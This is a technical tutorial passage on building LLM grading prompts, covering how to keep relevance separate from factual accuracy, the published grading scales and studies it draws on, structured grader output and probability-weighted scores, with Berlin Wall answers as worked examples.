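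The distinction matters because the two failures usually need different fixes. A model that gives many answers like C needs better facts. If it gives many answers like D, that suggests it misreads questions, avoids them or works from the wrong documents.

### Why matching a reference already requires relevance

A relevance grade and a grade for agreement with the reference don't place D correctly in the two-by-two table. The reference answers this particular question, so an answer must address the question to match it. D doesn't, so it fails the comparison even though all its facts are true.

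| Answer | Relevance | Truth of its statements | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full | True | Full |
| B | Partial | True | Partial |
| C | Full | False | None |
| D | None | True | None |

Agreement with the reference therefore depends on more than whether an answer is true. A report that calls this grade "accuracy" and counts D as inaccurate will make readers think the model made something up.

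The grader has to check D's claims separately to show that D is true. D makes four claims: the Wall went up in August 1961, it began as barbed wire, it later consisted of concrete slabs, and it had watchtowers. The reference mentions none of these, so the grader needs another source, such as a history of the Wall. A refusal makes no claims, so its share of true claims is 0/0. The developer should record that as "no claims", since counting it as 100% would make a model that refuses everything look perfectly accurate.

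Many developers can skip this extra check, because grades for relevance and agreement with the reference are enough to separate C (relevant but Incorrect) from D (irrelevant and Incorrect). Comparing the two grades can also reveal errors without any further grading. If an answer fully matches a sound reference but gets no credit for relevance, then one of the graders probably made a mistake, or the reference doesn't answer its own question.

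### Scales that merge the two qualities

Some published scales combine relevance and accuracy in a single grade. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that answer questions about the essays of five modern Chinese writers. Its grader receives the question, a reference answer and a list of claims a good answer should contain. It marks each claim as supported, partial, missing or contradicted, notes any irrelevant content, and then gives a score from 0 to 3.

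An answer can score 0 because it misses the core claims, contradicts them, buries them in irrelevant material or has nothing to do with the question. Middle scores are also ambiguous, since an answer can get a 2 because it omits minor points or because it covers nearly everything but adds some irrelevant content.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) combined relevance and accuracy differently when they assessed AI tools for legal research. Human graders labelled the tools' responses to about 200 legal questions. A response was Correct if it was both factually correct and relevant, and Incorrect if it contained any false information. Refusal covered responses that declined to answer or were irrelevant.

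The table applies both schemes to the Berlin Wall answers. The last row is answer A followed by the whole text of answer D.

| Answer | Likely score under Wu and colleagues | Label under Magesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Correct |
| B | 1 | Correct |
| C | 0 | Incorrect |
| D | 0 | Refusal |
| A followed by D | 1 or 2 | Correct |

Wu and colleagues' scale gives C and D the same score, and may give B the same score as a complete answer with too much padding. Magesh and colleagues separate C from D but group D with "I cannot answer that question." They also count an incomplete answer as Correct, so A and B get the same label.

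These choices can make headline figures hard to interpret. Magesh and colleagues count both refusals and correct responses that cite no sources as "incomplete". One product, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete responses to more than 60% of the questions. That figure alone doesn't show how often the tool declined to answer, answered a different question or only left out a citation.

A merged scale is reasonable when only the overall usefulness of an answer matters. Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether better evidence leads to better answers, and one score was enough for that. Their grader also outputs a verdict on each claim and a note on irrelevant content, so a developer who keeps the full output can recover much of the detail missing from the score.

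### A published relevance prompt

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) needed a relevance grade that left out other qualities. They had altered the internal activations of language models to make their writing sound less like AI, and wanted to know whether the text still did what the user had asked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded relevance with one prompt and fluency with another. It compared two texts at a time and gave each its own score from 1 to 5.

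The relevance prompt contains no reference answer. It defines relevance by topic, form (such as a short story or a news article) and explicit instructions. The table summarizes its five levels and shows which of the Berlin Wall answers would probably fall under each.

| Score | Description, in brief | Berlin Wall answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Completely addresses the topic, the intent, the form and all explicit constraints | A and C |
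| 4 | Addresses the main request with only minor gaps | |
| 3 | On the right topic but misses major parts or drifts substantially | B |
| 2 | Has only a tangential connection or misses most of what was required | D |
| 1 | Addresses a different task or makes no meaningful attempt | |

D could also get a 1, since describing how the Wall was built is arguably a different task.

The prompt then gives an *instruction to ignore*, a sentence that names qualities the grader must leave out of the current judgment. These include grammar, elegance, persuasiveness, confidence and factual accuracy. The prompt also states that it excludes factual errors because a separate evaluation covers them.

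The exclusion has one exception. If the user explicitly asks for real, cited, current, verifiable or evidence-based information, a response that does not attempt to provide it loses relevance. For example, if the Berlin Wall question ended with "Cite a source," an answer with no source should lose relevance because it ignores part of the request. An answer that cited an invented book would lose accuracy but not relevance, because it attempted to provide a source.

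Anand and colleagues compared the grader's scores with those of one team member, who scored 60 pairs of texts under similar instructions. The two favoured the same kind of text in every comparison, but they differed on how much relevance the altered models had lost. The grader scored the altered models' texts 0.74 points lower on average than those of the unaltered models, while the team member found no average difference. The altered texts were also somewhat less fluent, which may have affected the grader's relevance scores. Chance could also explain the gap, since this comparison had only 20 human-scored pairs.

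### A relevance prompt for the Berlin Wall question

The prompt below adapts these ideas to scoring one answer at a time. It has three levels because the question has only two parts.

| Part | Wording or content |
|---|---|
| Data | The question and the candidate answer, between markers, with no reference answer |
| Task | Judge only whether the answer addresses the question. |
| Definition | An answer addresses a part of the question if it offers something that would settle that part, supposing it were true. |
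| Full | Addresses every part of the question. |
| Partial | Addresses at least one part but not every part. |
| None | Addresses no part, even if the answer is on the same subject. |
| Instruction to ignore | Do not consider whether any statement is true. A wrong date still addresses a question about when something happened. A separate request checks accuracy. |
| Exception | If the question asks for sources or evidence, treat that as one of its parts. Do not check whether the sources are real. |
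| Example: Full | "On 3 May 1975, because the guards went on strike." Both parts have an answer, and it does not matter here that both are false. |
| Example: None | "The wall was about 155 kilometres long." This is true and on the subject, but it does not say when or why the wall opened. |

Leaving the reference answer out of the prompt makes errors harder for the grader to notice. A grader that can see "9 November 1989" next to answer C's "9 November 1988" may lower the relevance grade because the dates differ. But the grader may also know the right date from its training, so the prompt still needs an instruction to ignore factual errors.

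The examples deliberately pair a false answer with Full and a true one with None. If every relevant example were also accurate, a grader could match the example grades by judging accuracy instead of relevance.

The grader should also judge relevance in a separate request, because if it has just written that answer C has the wrong year, that may influence its judgment of C's relevance.

### Refusals, false premises and partial answers

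A relevance prompt also needs rules for answers that respond to a question without simply answering it.

| Question | Candidate answer | Relevance | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Berlin Wall open, and why that night? | I don't know. | None | It settles neither part. |
| Same | 9 November 1989, but I don't know why that night. | Partial | It settles the date only. |
| Same | The Berlin Wall opened when it did for several important reasons. | None | It restates the question and settles nothing. |
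| Same | Answer A followed by answer D | Full | It settles both parts, despite the padding. |
| Same | The Berlin Wall never opened. | Full | If this were true, the question would have no other answer. |
| Why did the Berlin Wall open in 1988? | It didn't. It opened in 1989. | Full | It corrects the premise. |
| Same | Because Moscow ordered it. | Full | It offers a reason, although it accepts a false premise. |

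Anand and colleagues' prompt gives a lower relevance grade to an answer that refuses a harmless request or offers only generic policy language. This is sensible, but a refusal then gets the same low grade as an answer like D unless refusals have their own label, such as SimpleQA's "Not attempted". Refusals of harmful requests need a separate rule, because the developer may want the model to decline. The simplest rule is to leave those requests out of the relevance average and grade them on whether the model refused.

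**False premises.** Magesh and colleagues included 22 questions that rest on a mistaken view of the law. They wanted the response to refute the mistake. For these questions only, they also accepted a refusal that mentions finding no relevant sources.

That rule works when someone has already marked which premises are false. Without such marks, the grader would have to judge accuracy to decide whether a premise is true. The prompt above avoids this by telling the grader to give Full to any answer that would settle the question if it were true. "The Berlin Wall never opened" then gets full relevance, which looks odd, but its accuracy grade will be Incorrect. A model that denied every premise could get a perfect relevance score, so the relevance grade alone is unsuitable for ranking or training models.

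Magesh and colleagues count partial answers as correct, while Anand and colleagues' prompt takes off points for missing parts. Taking off points is better when relevance has its own grade, because completeness is then part of what the grade measures. The accuracy grade may also be lower because of a missing part, as B's is when the reference contains both the date and the cause. If the developer adds the two grades, B loses credit twice for the same omission. Reporting the grades separately avoids this.

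Anand and colleagues' prompt treats drifting off topic as a loss of relevance. The three-level prompt does not, because incomplete answers and complete answers with too much background would then both be labeled Partial. A developer who cares about padding can add a yes-or-no question about whether much of the answer is irrelevant to the question.

### Relevance scales from search

Developers looking for a ready-made relevance scale will often find one designed for search engines. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, has people grade passages in some tasks as 0 (non-relevant), 1 (related), 2 (highly relevant) or 3 (perfectly relevant). TREC reserves the top grade for a passage that is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.

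The top grade, 3, requires "the exact answer", which can lead assessors to consider accuracy. C gives an exact date, but the wrong one. An assessor who knows the history might refuse to give it a 3, while another might do so because it looks like a direct answer. This rarely matters in search, where people want passages that contain the right answer. In a prompt that should ignore accuracy, "the exact answer" should become "a direct answer, whether right or wrong". D would get a 1, because it is related to the question but doesn't answer it.

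Graders also tend to score too high on this scale. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) grade passages from two TREC collections. They used both the four-grade scale and a yes-or-no version, then compared the grades with human labels. The table gives the range across models and collections.

| | Four grades | Yes or no |
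|---|---|---|
| Grade higher than the human label | 45–67% | 19–45% |
| Grade lower than the human label | 5–12% | 2–11% |
| Kappa with the human labels | 0.09–0.24 | 0.16–0.42 |

With four grades, the models rarely gave a non-relevant passage the top grade, but often called it marginally or moderately relevant. An answer like D would benefit from this, because it shares a subject with the question. The models' confidence didn't help to find the mistakes, because the average probability they assigned to their chosen label was nearly as high for wrong labels as for right ones, and sometimes higher.

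Yu and colleagues also merged the four grades into two after grading, counting 2 and 3 as relevant. This produced less inflation than asking directly for a yes or no, although the earlier figures seem to favour yes-or-no labels. Another reason to offer three levels is that the grader may use the middle one for passages that are merely on the subject.

Part of the inflation comes from words that the passage shares with the question. Yu and colleagues took passages that both people and the models had called non-relevant, and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence was one of the following:

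- **An answer in other words:** a statement that these orange cyprinids keep increasing in size throughout their lives.
- **The query's words without an answer:** a statement that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping.
- **The query itself.**

Repeating the query raised grades sharply for some models. Gemma-3-4B gave the top grade to most of the non-relevant passages when they began with the query, while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were less affected. Passages that did answer the query, but in unfamiliar words, usually got only a 1 or a 2. A grader with these weaknesses might raise D's grade if the answer began by repeating the question, and might undervalue an answer that never used the words "Berlin Wall". This is a good reason to include an answer that only restates the question among the examples in a relevance prompt.

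All four models are small, and search passages differ from answers written for a user. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about a current large model, but any grader is worth checking for errors in the same direction.

### How factual errors affect other grades

The prompt above relies on the grader to leave accuracy out of its judgment. Early evidence on whether graders can do this was discouraging. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 good texts, including summaries and paraphrases, and altered them in 18 ways, each designed to damage one quality and leave unrelated qualities alone. The graders, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, scored the original and altered versions on 11 criteria, though GPT-4 scored only a fifth of the texts.

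In one summary, for example, Josh wanted a tablet, and his friend Brian said other brands were better than Apple. In the altered version, Brian said Apple was the best brand. This contradicted the source but was just as easy to read, so the summary's fluency and coherence scores should not have changed. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell on a five-point scale.

| Alteration | Fall on the targeted criterion | Fall in fluency | Fall in coherence |
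|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 3.68 (non-contradiction) | 2.80 | 2.91 |
| A different person or thing | 2.91 (non-contradiction) | 1.97 | 1.91 |
| Added details that the source does not support | 2.17 (non-hallucination) | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Facts that conflicted with the source lowered every score, while unsupported details had much less effect on the fluency and coherence scores. An answer that gives the wrong year conflicts with a correct reference in the same way, which is another reason to leave the reference out of a relevance prompt.

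GPT-4 detected the intended damage better than GPT-3.5, but it also changed the unrelated scores more. The length and detail of the definitions made little difference. The scores fell even when Hu and colleagues removed the criterion from the prompt, so the graders seem to have penalised contradictions by default.

Hu and colleagues also told the graders to rely only on the criterion provided, which is close to telling them to ignore everything else. This brought only slight and unstable improvements. They then tried having the grader list the relevant problems before scoring, having it check its own evaluation, and showing it the definitions of the other criteria. These changes helped to varying degrees, but none had a large effect in every case.

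These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the graders are several generations old. The 18 alterations also didn't test relevance. Still, the results show that a clear definition alone may not stop accuracy from affecting another grade, and the method is easy to apply to relevance.

### The halo audit of August 2026

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measures the halo effect, which was Rao and Callison-Burch's reason for judging each criterion in its own request. In the study, 12 models scored 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of Brazil's national school exam. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

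Scores for different qualities can rise together simply because good writers are good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the grader's severity and the difficulty of the competency. The *residual* is the actual score minus the predicted score. Positive residuals on all five competencies suggest that one general impression raised all of a grader's scores for an essay. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between the residuals for different competencies.

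The planned comparison suggested that models have more halo than people, with an average of 0.264 for models and 0.148 for trained human raters. The gap of 0.116 just passed the 0.10 threshold Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the people had scored English essays on different qualities, so the gap could have come from the essays or the scoring system.

Sunkavalli then had the models score two sets of the English essays on the same qualities as the human raters. The result reversed.

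| Comparison | Model graders | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Planned: Portuguese essays for models, English for people | Average 0.264 | Average 0.148 |
| Same English essays, set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same English essays, set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model had more halo than the more affected human rater in either set, but this doesn't establish that models have less halo than people. The human raters' halo values rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when Sunkavalli analysed them together with the models. Sunkavalli also ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result and receiving a critical review. Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved and recommends a new preregistered test.

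The audit gives clearer support to scoring each competency in a separate request, which lowered the median halo of six cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16, with five of the six improving. This part of the audit was exploratory and concerned essay qualities, not relevance and accuracy. The result still makes separate requests a sensible choice when a grade is meant to exclude another quality.

### Relevant but wrong answers about Colombian law

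In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between grades for correctness and relevance, which suggests that accuracy did not strongly affect the relevance grades. They asked 15 models 737 open-ended legal questions and graded all 11,055 answers with RAGAS, an open-source evaluation toolkit. Correctness measured agreement with an expert's reference answer, averaged over two grader models. Relevance, which RAGAS calls relevancy, measured how directly an answer addressed the question.

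Across all the answers, the correlation between relevancy and correctness was 0.08. The models averaged between 0.73 and 0.82 on relevancy, but only between 0.31 and 0.45 on correctness. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Relevancy | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.824 | 0.340 |
| Nova Lite 1.0 | 0.811 | 0.309 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.792 | 0.451 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.758 | 0.447 |

Qwen2.5 72B had the highest relevancy of the 15 models but ranked in the lower half for correctness. Across the models' averages, relevancy and correctness had a correlation of −0.46, though with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.08). Answer length may also contribute, since models with longer answers tended to score higher on correctness and Qwen2.5 72B wrote the shortest answers. A short answer may stay closer to the question but contain fewer of the facts in the reference.

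The result is strong evidence that relevance can't substitute for accuracy. Someone who used the relevancy score to filter out bad legal advice would miss most of the errors.

The near-zero correlation between relevance scores and accuracy is weak evidence that graders can ignore accuracy when told to. Nearly all the answers addressed the question, so the relevance scores barely varied, and a score that barely varies can't correlate strongly with anything. The correlation would probably have been higher if the dataset had contained many answers like D, which had low relevance and didn't match the reference. Random relevance scores would also have produced a correlation near zero.

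The standard RAGAS method also scores relevance indirectly. A model reads the answer and writes questions that the answer would fit, and the score depends on how similar these are to the original question. Answer C would lead to questions about when and why the Wall opened, whatever year it gave. Errors therefore have less opportunity to lower the score than when a grader rates the answer directly.

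### Testing the instruction to ignore accuracy

None of the studies described here directly tested an instruction to ignore accuracy in a relevance prompt. Hu and colleagues came closest, but they used older models and other criteria. A developer can run the test by changing one fact in answers that are on the question:

1. Collect answers that people have graded as fully relevant, so that their scores have room to fall.
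2. Make a copy of each answer with one fact changed, such as 1989 to 1988 in answer A. Keep the length, wording and subject the same. Changing "Berlin Wall" to "Great Wall" would not work, because the answer would then really be less relevant.
3. Ask the grader in a separate request whether the changed answer is accurate, and keep only the pairs in which it notices the error. An error that the grader can't detect can't affect the relevance grade, so including it would make the instruction look better than it is.
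4. Grade the relevance of both versions in separate requests.
5. Subtract each original score from the changed answer's score, and average the differences.

In symbols, if rᵢ is the relevance of an original answer, rᵢ′ is the relevance of its changed copy and n is the number of pairs, then:

mean change = [(r₁′ − r₁) + … + (rₙ′ − rₙ)] / n

The mean change should be close to zero. Suppose None counts as 0, Partial as 1 and Full as 2, and 200 pairs remain after step 3. The relevance grade stays the same in 170 pairs, falls by one level in 25 and rises by one level in 5.

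mean change = (−25 + 5) / 200 = −0.10

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to −0.05, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 40 pairs and the same proportions of rises and falls, the interval would run from about −0.22 to 0.02, which includes zero, so a small test can miss a modest effect.

To find out whether the instruction helps, the developer should grade the same pairs again without it. These invented results show how to read the comparison.

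| Prompt | Original answers | Changed answers | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction to ignore | 1.92 | 1.32 | −0.60 |
| With the instruction to ignore | 1.92 | 1.82 | −0.10 |

Here the instruction reduces a 0.60-point drop to 0.10 points. If the examples in the prompt also show that false answers can be relevant, they should stay in both versions of the prompt, so that the comparison measures only the effect of the instruction.

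Whether a remaining drop of 0.10 matters depends on the systems being compared. Suppose two systems are equally relevant, but 40% of one system's answers contain a factual error and 10% of the other's do. If each of those answers loses 0.10 on average, the first system's relevance score falls by 0.04 and the second's by 0.01. The less accurate system then scores 0.03 lower on relevance only because it makes more factual errors. That gap is negligible if the developer cares about differences of 0.20, but not if the top systems are only 0.03 apart. Without the instruction, the false gap would be 0.18.

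A mean change near zero is not enough, because a grader that gives every answer Full would also produce one. The developer should therefore include answers like D, which are true and on the same subject but don't address the question, and check that they score close to 0. It also helps to report how many grades changed in each direction, since rises and falls can cancel out, and to regrade some unchanged answers to see how much grades vary when the answer stays the same.

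If accuracy still affects the relevance grade, the developer can add another example of a false but relevant answer and repeat the test on new pairs. If that doesn't help, a method that never asks for a direct rating, such as the one in RAGAS, may work better.

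## Grading steps, written reasons and output format

A grader with clear criteria and labels can still reach a verdict before comparing the whole answer with the reference. The prompt can reduce this risk by specifying the order of the grading steps and the output format.

### A grading procedure in six steps

The following steps grade accuracy with the labels Correct, Partially Correct and Incorrect:

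1. Restate what the question asks, part by part.
2. List the claims in the reference answer and classify each as essential or minor.
3. For each claim, find the passage in the candidate answer that bears on it and copy it word for word. If no passage does, leave the quote empty.
4. Mark each claim as stated, missing or contradicted.
5. Apply the label rule to the marks.
6. Give the verdict.

The first two steps don't depend on the candidate answer, so the developer should complete them once per question and store the result with the reference.

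For answer B, the full output could look like this in JSON, a text format that programs can read:

```json
{
  "question_parts": ["when the Wall opened", "why it opened that night"],
  "claims": [
    {"claim": "9 November 1989", "importance": "essential",
     "quote": "It opened on 9 November 1989.", "mark": "stated"},
    {"claim": "mistaken announcement that new travel rules applied at once",
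     "importance": "essential", "quote": null, "mark": "missing"},
    {"claim": "an official made the announcement",
     "importance": "minor", "quote": null, "mark": "missing"}
  ],
  "reason": "Gives the date in the reference but no cause.",
  "label": "Partially Correct",
  "reference_problem": null
}
```

For each claim, the quote comes before the mark, so the grader has to look for evidence before it judges. Under the label rule, these marks make answer B Partially Correct. For answer C, the first entry would quote "9 November 1988" and be marked "contradicted".

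### Why prompts ask for reasons first

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. Written reasons can therefore affect the verdict only if they come before it.

The practice of giving graders written steps goes back to two papers from 2023, whose numbers are out of date because they come from much older models. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave a model the task and the criterion and had it write its own evaluation steps. For the coherence of a news summary, it wrote three: identify the article's main points, check that the summary covers them in a clear order, and assign a score. The steps then became part of the grading prompt. They were instructions for grading any summary, and the grader replied with only a number, without written reasons. GPT-4's rank correlation with human scores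 averaged 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them.

*A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) found that grading steps did not consistently help ChatGPT. They raised its correlation with human scores from 0.344 to 0.450 for coherence but lowered it from 0.361 to 0.319 for fluency. The steps often only paraphrased the criteria.

Chiang and Lee then removed the generated steps and varied what ChatGPT had to write. The table shows how its scores correlated with human scores for the same summaries.

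| Reply | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Free text | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Asking for an explanation helped even when the explanation came after the score and so could not have affected it. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its score gives one that is easier to explain. Most of the free-text replies were also just numbers, so some of the improvement came from the wording of the request rather than from written reasoning.

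### Whether written reasons still help

Newer results depend on the model and the task. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. When GPT-4o wrote a brief explanation first, its accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 85.1%, compared with 84.0% without one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the explanation lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 69.6%.

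*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most graders became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation. On hard cases, a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly.

Other studies tested models that can reason before they reply, and the results of two seem to conflict on mathematics. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, switched reasoning on and off in three small Qwen3 models that chose between two answers. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It helped little with safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made the models' choices worse. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, had small models grade single answers against a reference, either in at most ten tokens or with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. Of the 13 models that could do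 both, 8 were more accurate in mathematics without reasoning, and 8 were more accurate on general questions with it. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on one set of questions about what a pronoun refers to.

The reference answer probably explains the difference. A grader choosing between two solutions has to work out which is right, but a grader with a reference may only need to match a number. The quick prompt in *SLMJury* also told the grader to look only at the final answer, which may account for some of its advantage. For the Berlin Wall question, reasoning is therefore more likely to help with grading the cause, which can be worded in many ways, than the date.

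Reasoning can take less computation than other ways of improving a grader. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), small Qwen3 models were about 10 percentage points more accurate with reasoning on, and used less than twice the computation. Adding worked examples to the non-reasoning versions brought modest gains and used more than eight times the computation.

None of these studies added written steps to the prompt of a model that already reasons before replying, so it is unknown whether the six-step procedure makes such a grader more accurate. Its more certain benefit is a record of quotes and marks that a person or program can check. Long explanations are harder to check, and Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o's written reasoning sometimes led it to overrule the reference.

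### Why a reason may not explain the verdict

A grader's written reason may not be what led to its verdict, even when the reason comes first. A grader might mark an answer down because it is short, but write that it omits a cause the rubric requires. The verdict would be right, but the same grader could also mark down a complete answer of the same length. A developer who trusted the written reason would not notice the problem.

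*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* raises the same concern about free-form explanations. Its grading system, RULERS, has the grader support its judgments with quotes that a program can check.

### How RULERS works

RULERS has three stages. In the first, a model converts a human rubric into a fixed specification with the qualities to score, a 20-item checklist, descriptions of the score levels and rules for evidence. The system stores this text with a hash, a short code that would change if anyone edited the text, and uses the same version for every answer. Reusing one version matters because conversions of the same rubric can differ. When GPT-4o converted each rubric three times, it always produced 20 items and added almost nothing that the rubric did not support, but the kinds of evidence it required varied considerably.

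In the second stage, a program numbers the sentences and paragraphs of the text. The grader marks each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and cites evidence. For a narrow item, such as whether an essay states a position, the grader must copy words from a numbered sentence, and the program checks that the words appear in that sentence. For broader items, the grader can cite a paragraph or give a short diagnosis with supporting quotes. If an item is too subjective to support with a quote, the grader lowers its confidence or flags the text for human review.

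The program then adds up the marks. If a quality has m items with marks d₁ to dₘ, the share of available marks is:

share = (d₁ + … + dₘ) / 2m

Marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 6/10, or 0.6. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

The third stage adjusts for graders that are stricter or more lenient than people. RULERS uses 200 texts with human scores to fit a regression that predicts the human score from the grader's scores and a few other signals, such as its confidence. It then matches the distribution of the predictions to the distribution of the human scores. For example, if people gave the lowest score to 10% of those texts, the lowest 10% of predictions also get that score.

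In one worked example, a student's essay urges readers to join a programme called the Seagoing Cowboys. The grader gave full marks for a clear position but partial marks for explaining how the evidence supports it. The essay scored 4, 4, 3 and 3 on the four qualities, and the third stage turned these into a final score of 4, the same as the human score.

### What RULERS gained

The experiments covered four benchmarks: ASAP 2.0 (school essays), DREsS (essays by learners of English), SummHF (summaries) and WebNLG (sentences written from structured data). They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreements in proportion to the square of their size.

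RULERS agreed with people more than four other methods did in 14 of 16 combinations of benchmark and grader model. The exceptions were both Llama models on SummHF, where CheckEval, a simpler checklist method, did better. But only RULERS was adjusted to the human scale in this comparison. The table shows a fairer test with GPT-4o mini, in which the other methods' final scores received the same kind of adjustment.

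| Benchmark | One direct score | Direct score, adjusted | Best adjusted rival | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| DREsS | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| SummHF | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 |
| WebNLG | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 |

RULERS has a large advantage on essays, but on SummHF and WebNLG the advantage is too small to rule out chance. It also needs enough human scores. With only 50 human scores on SummHF, it reached 0.281, compared with 0.362 for an adjusted direct score.

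Even for essays, the comparison may unfairly favour RULERS. In the worked example, its regression also used the essay's length, while the adjustment for the rival methods used only their final scores. Length often helps predict essay scores, and none of the reported tests removed it from the regression.

Removing any one of three parts of the method lowered agreement on all four benchmarks. Agreement fell by 0.02 to 0.07 without the fixed specification, 0.02 to 0.05 without quoted evidence, and 0.04 to 0.11 without matching the spread of human scores. Several of these losses are within the margin of error. The method used about 4,800 tokens per ASAP essay, compared with 1,400 for a direct score.

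For a grader that compares answers with a reference, fixing the list of claims and checking quotes are the easiest parts to adopt. A quote check only confirms that the quoted words appear in the answer, not that they support the grader's judgment. If the grader cited "It opened on 9 November 1989." as evidence that answer B gives the cause, the check would pass, even though the sentence gives only a date.

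### Output that a program can read

A fixed set of fields lets a program do the parts of grading that need no judgment. The program can check that every quote appears in the answer, apply the label rule to the marks and calculate totals. A language model can make mistakes in any of these, and the *RubricBench* graders sometimes ignored a failure they had found.

Asking the grader for its own label still helps catch errors. If the grader marks the cause as missing from answer B but labels the answer Correct, either the marks or the label is wrong.

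The program should accept only exact labels, because a search for the word "correct" anywhere in the reply would also find it in "Incorrect" and "Partially Correct". The token limit should also leave room for models that reason before they answer. Three of the models that Laddha and colleagues tested always do this, and they used up a ten-token limit before reaching a verdict.

Some replies will still be unreadable. Laddha and colleagues record these as Undefined and report how often they occur. Their best graders gave a readable verdict more than 99.8% of the time, but the smallest Llama model did so only 94% of the time with the ten-token limit, leaving about 3,900 of 64,824 judgments without a verdict.

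If the grading model fails to return a grade, a reasonable policy is to repeat the request once, then record "no grade" if it fails again. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are Correct, 10 are Incorrect and 10 have no grade. Leaving out the ungraded answers gives a score of 80/90, or 89%, while counting them as wrong gives 80%. The developer should look at some of the ungraded answers, because they may not be typical. If most of them are long, leaving them out gives short answers more weight in the score.

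### Scores weighted by label probabilities

Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. A program that has access to these probabilities can calculate an average score instead of taking the most likely one:

score = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

The result is the sum of each possible score s multiplied by its probability p. If a grader assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to scores of 1, 2 and 3, the result is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.1.

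| Probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.45, 0.00, 0.55 | 3 | 2.1 |

The weighted score separates the first two answers, which would otherwise tie. But it gives the first and third the same score, although the probability is mostly on 2 for one and split between 1 and 3 for the other. A developer who wants to find doubtful grades should keep the probabilities as well as the weighted score.

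In the G-Eval paper, Liu and colleagues used weighted scores because graders tended to repeat one number, which produced many ties. Weighting raised GPT-4's average correlation only from 0.502 to 0.514. Later evidence for weighting is stronger. Wang and colleagues found weighted scores more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found weighted scores better in most of their tests, which used small models and five scales.

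Weighting scores by their probability adds little when a grader writes an explanation first, because it then usually puts nearly all the probability on one score. When Wang and colleagues used weighted scores, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 comparisons and raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 72.7% to 79.3%.

The program also has to combine different spellings of the same label. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds the probabilities of all the tokens that express a label, then divides by the total for all labels. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.45, "YES" 0.15 and "No" 0.20, the probability of a yes is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. The remaining 0.20 belongs to tokens that aren't labels. Some commercial services return only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely label may be missing from the list.

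A grader can produce probabilities without writing anything. In *RubriX*, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) trained a model to compare an answer directly with each level description. It takes about 28 milliseconds per judgment once it has processed the rubric, but it provides no quotes or reasons to check. On new rubrics from the same sources as its training data, it chose the right level 75.4% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a prompted Qwen3-8B. However, the prompted model was more accurate on two of eight benchmarks with human labels.

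### Repeated grading and majority votes

If the probabilities are unavailable, the developer can approximate the weighted score by running the grader several times with some randomness and averaging the scores. The G-Eval paper did this for GPT-4, with 20 samples per summary. For labels, the usual method is a majority vote.

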